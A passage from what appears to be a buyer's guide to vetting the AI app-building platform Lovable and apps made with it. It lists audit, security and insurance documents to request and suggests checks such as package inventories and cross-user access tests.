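| Full AIUC-1 report | The auditor, the version of the standard, the agent and models in scope, the optional controls Lovable adopted and the failures for each type of risk |
| Latest quarterly retest, with any repair plan | Which weaknesses testers found most recently and whether Lovable has fixed them |
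| List of model and tool changes since the retest | How far the current agent differs from the one AIUC tested |
| Current SOC 2 Type II report | Who signed it, the period and categories it covers, and any controls that failed |
| Latest penetration test summary | Weaknesses in Lovable's own platform, as opposed to its agent |
| Written account of the April 2026 incident | What now prevents a change to permissions from exposing users' chats again |
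| List of subprocessors | Which other companies handle customers' data, including AI model providers |
| Insurance policy, if Lovable has one | The risk carrier, who can claim, the limit and the exclusions |

Someone buying an app made with Lovable needs documents from the app's owner instead. The trust page is a quick first check. The latest Deep Scan results would show whether the owner left any warnings unresolved, if the scan covered the version now online. The owner can also download an inventory of the app's software packages, which the trust page mentions but doesn't make public. The buyer's security staff could search it for abandoned packages or suspicious names such as `clinic-slot-picker`.

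The most useful document for an app that holds personal data would be a record of an access test. The tester should sign in as one user, alter the app's requests and try to read another user's data. Clicking through the pages with two accounts, as the physiotherapist did, is not enough.
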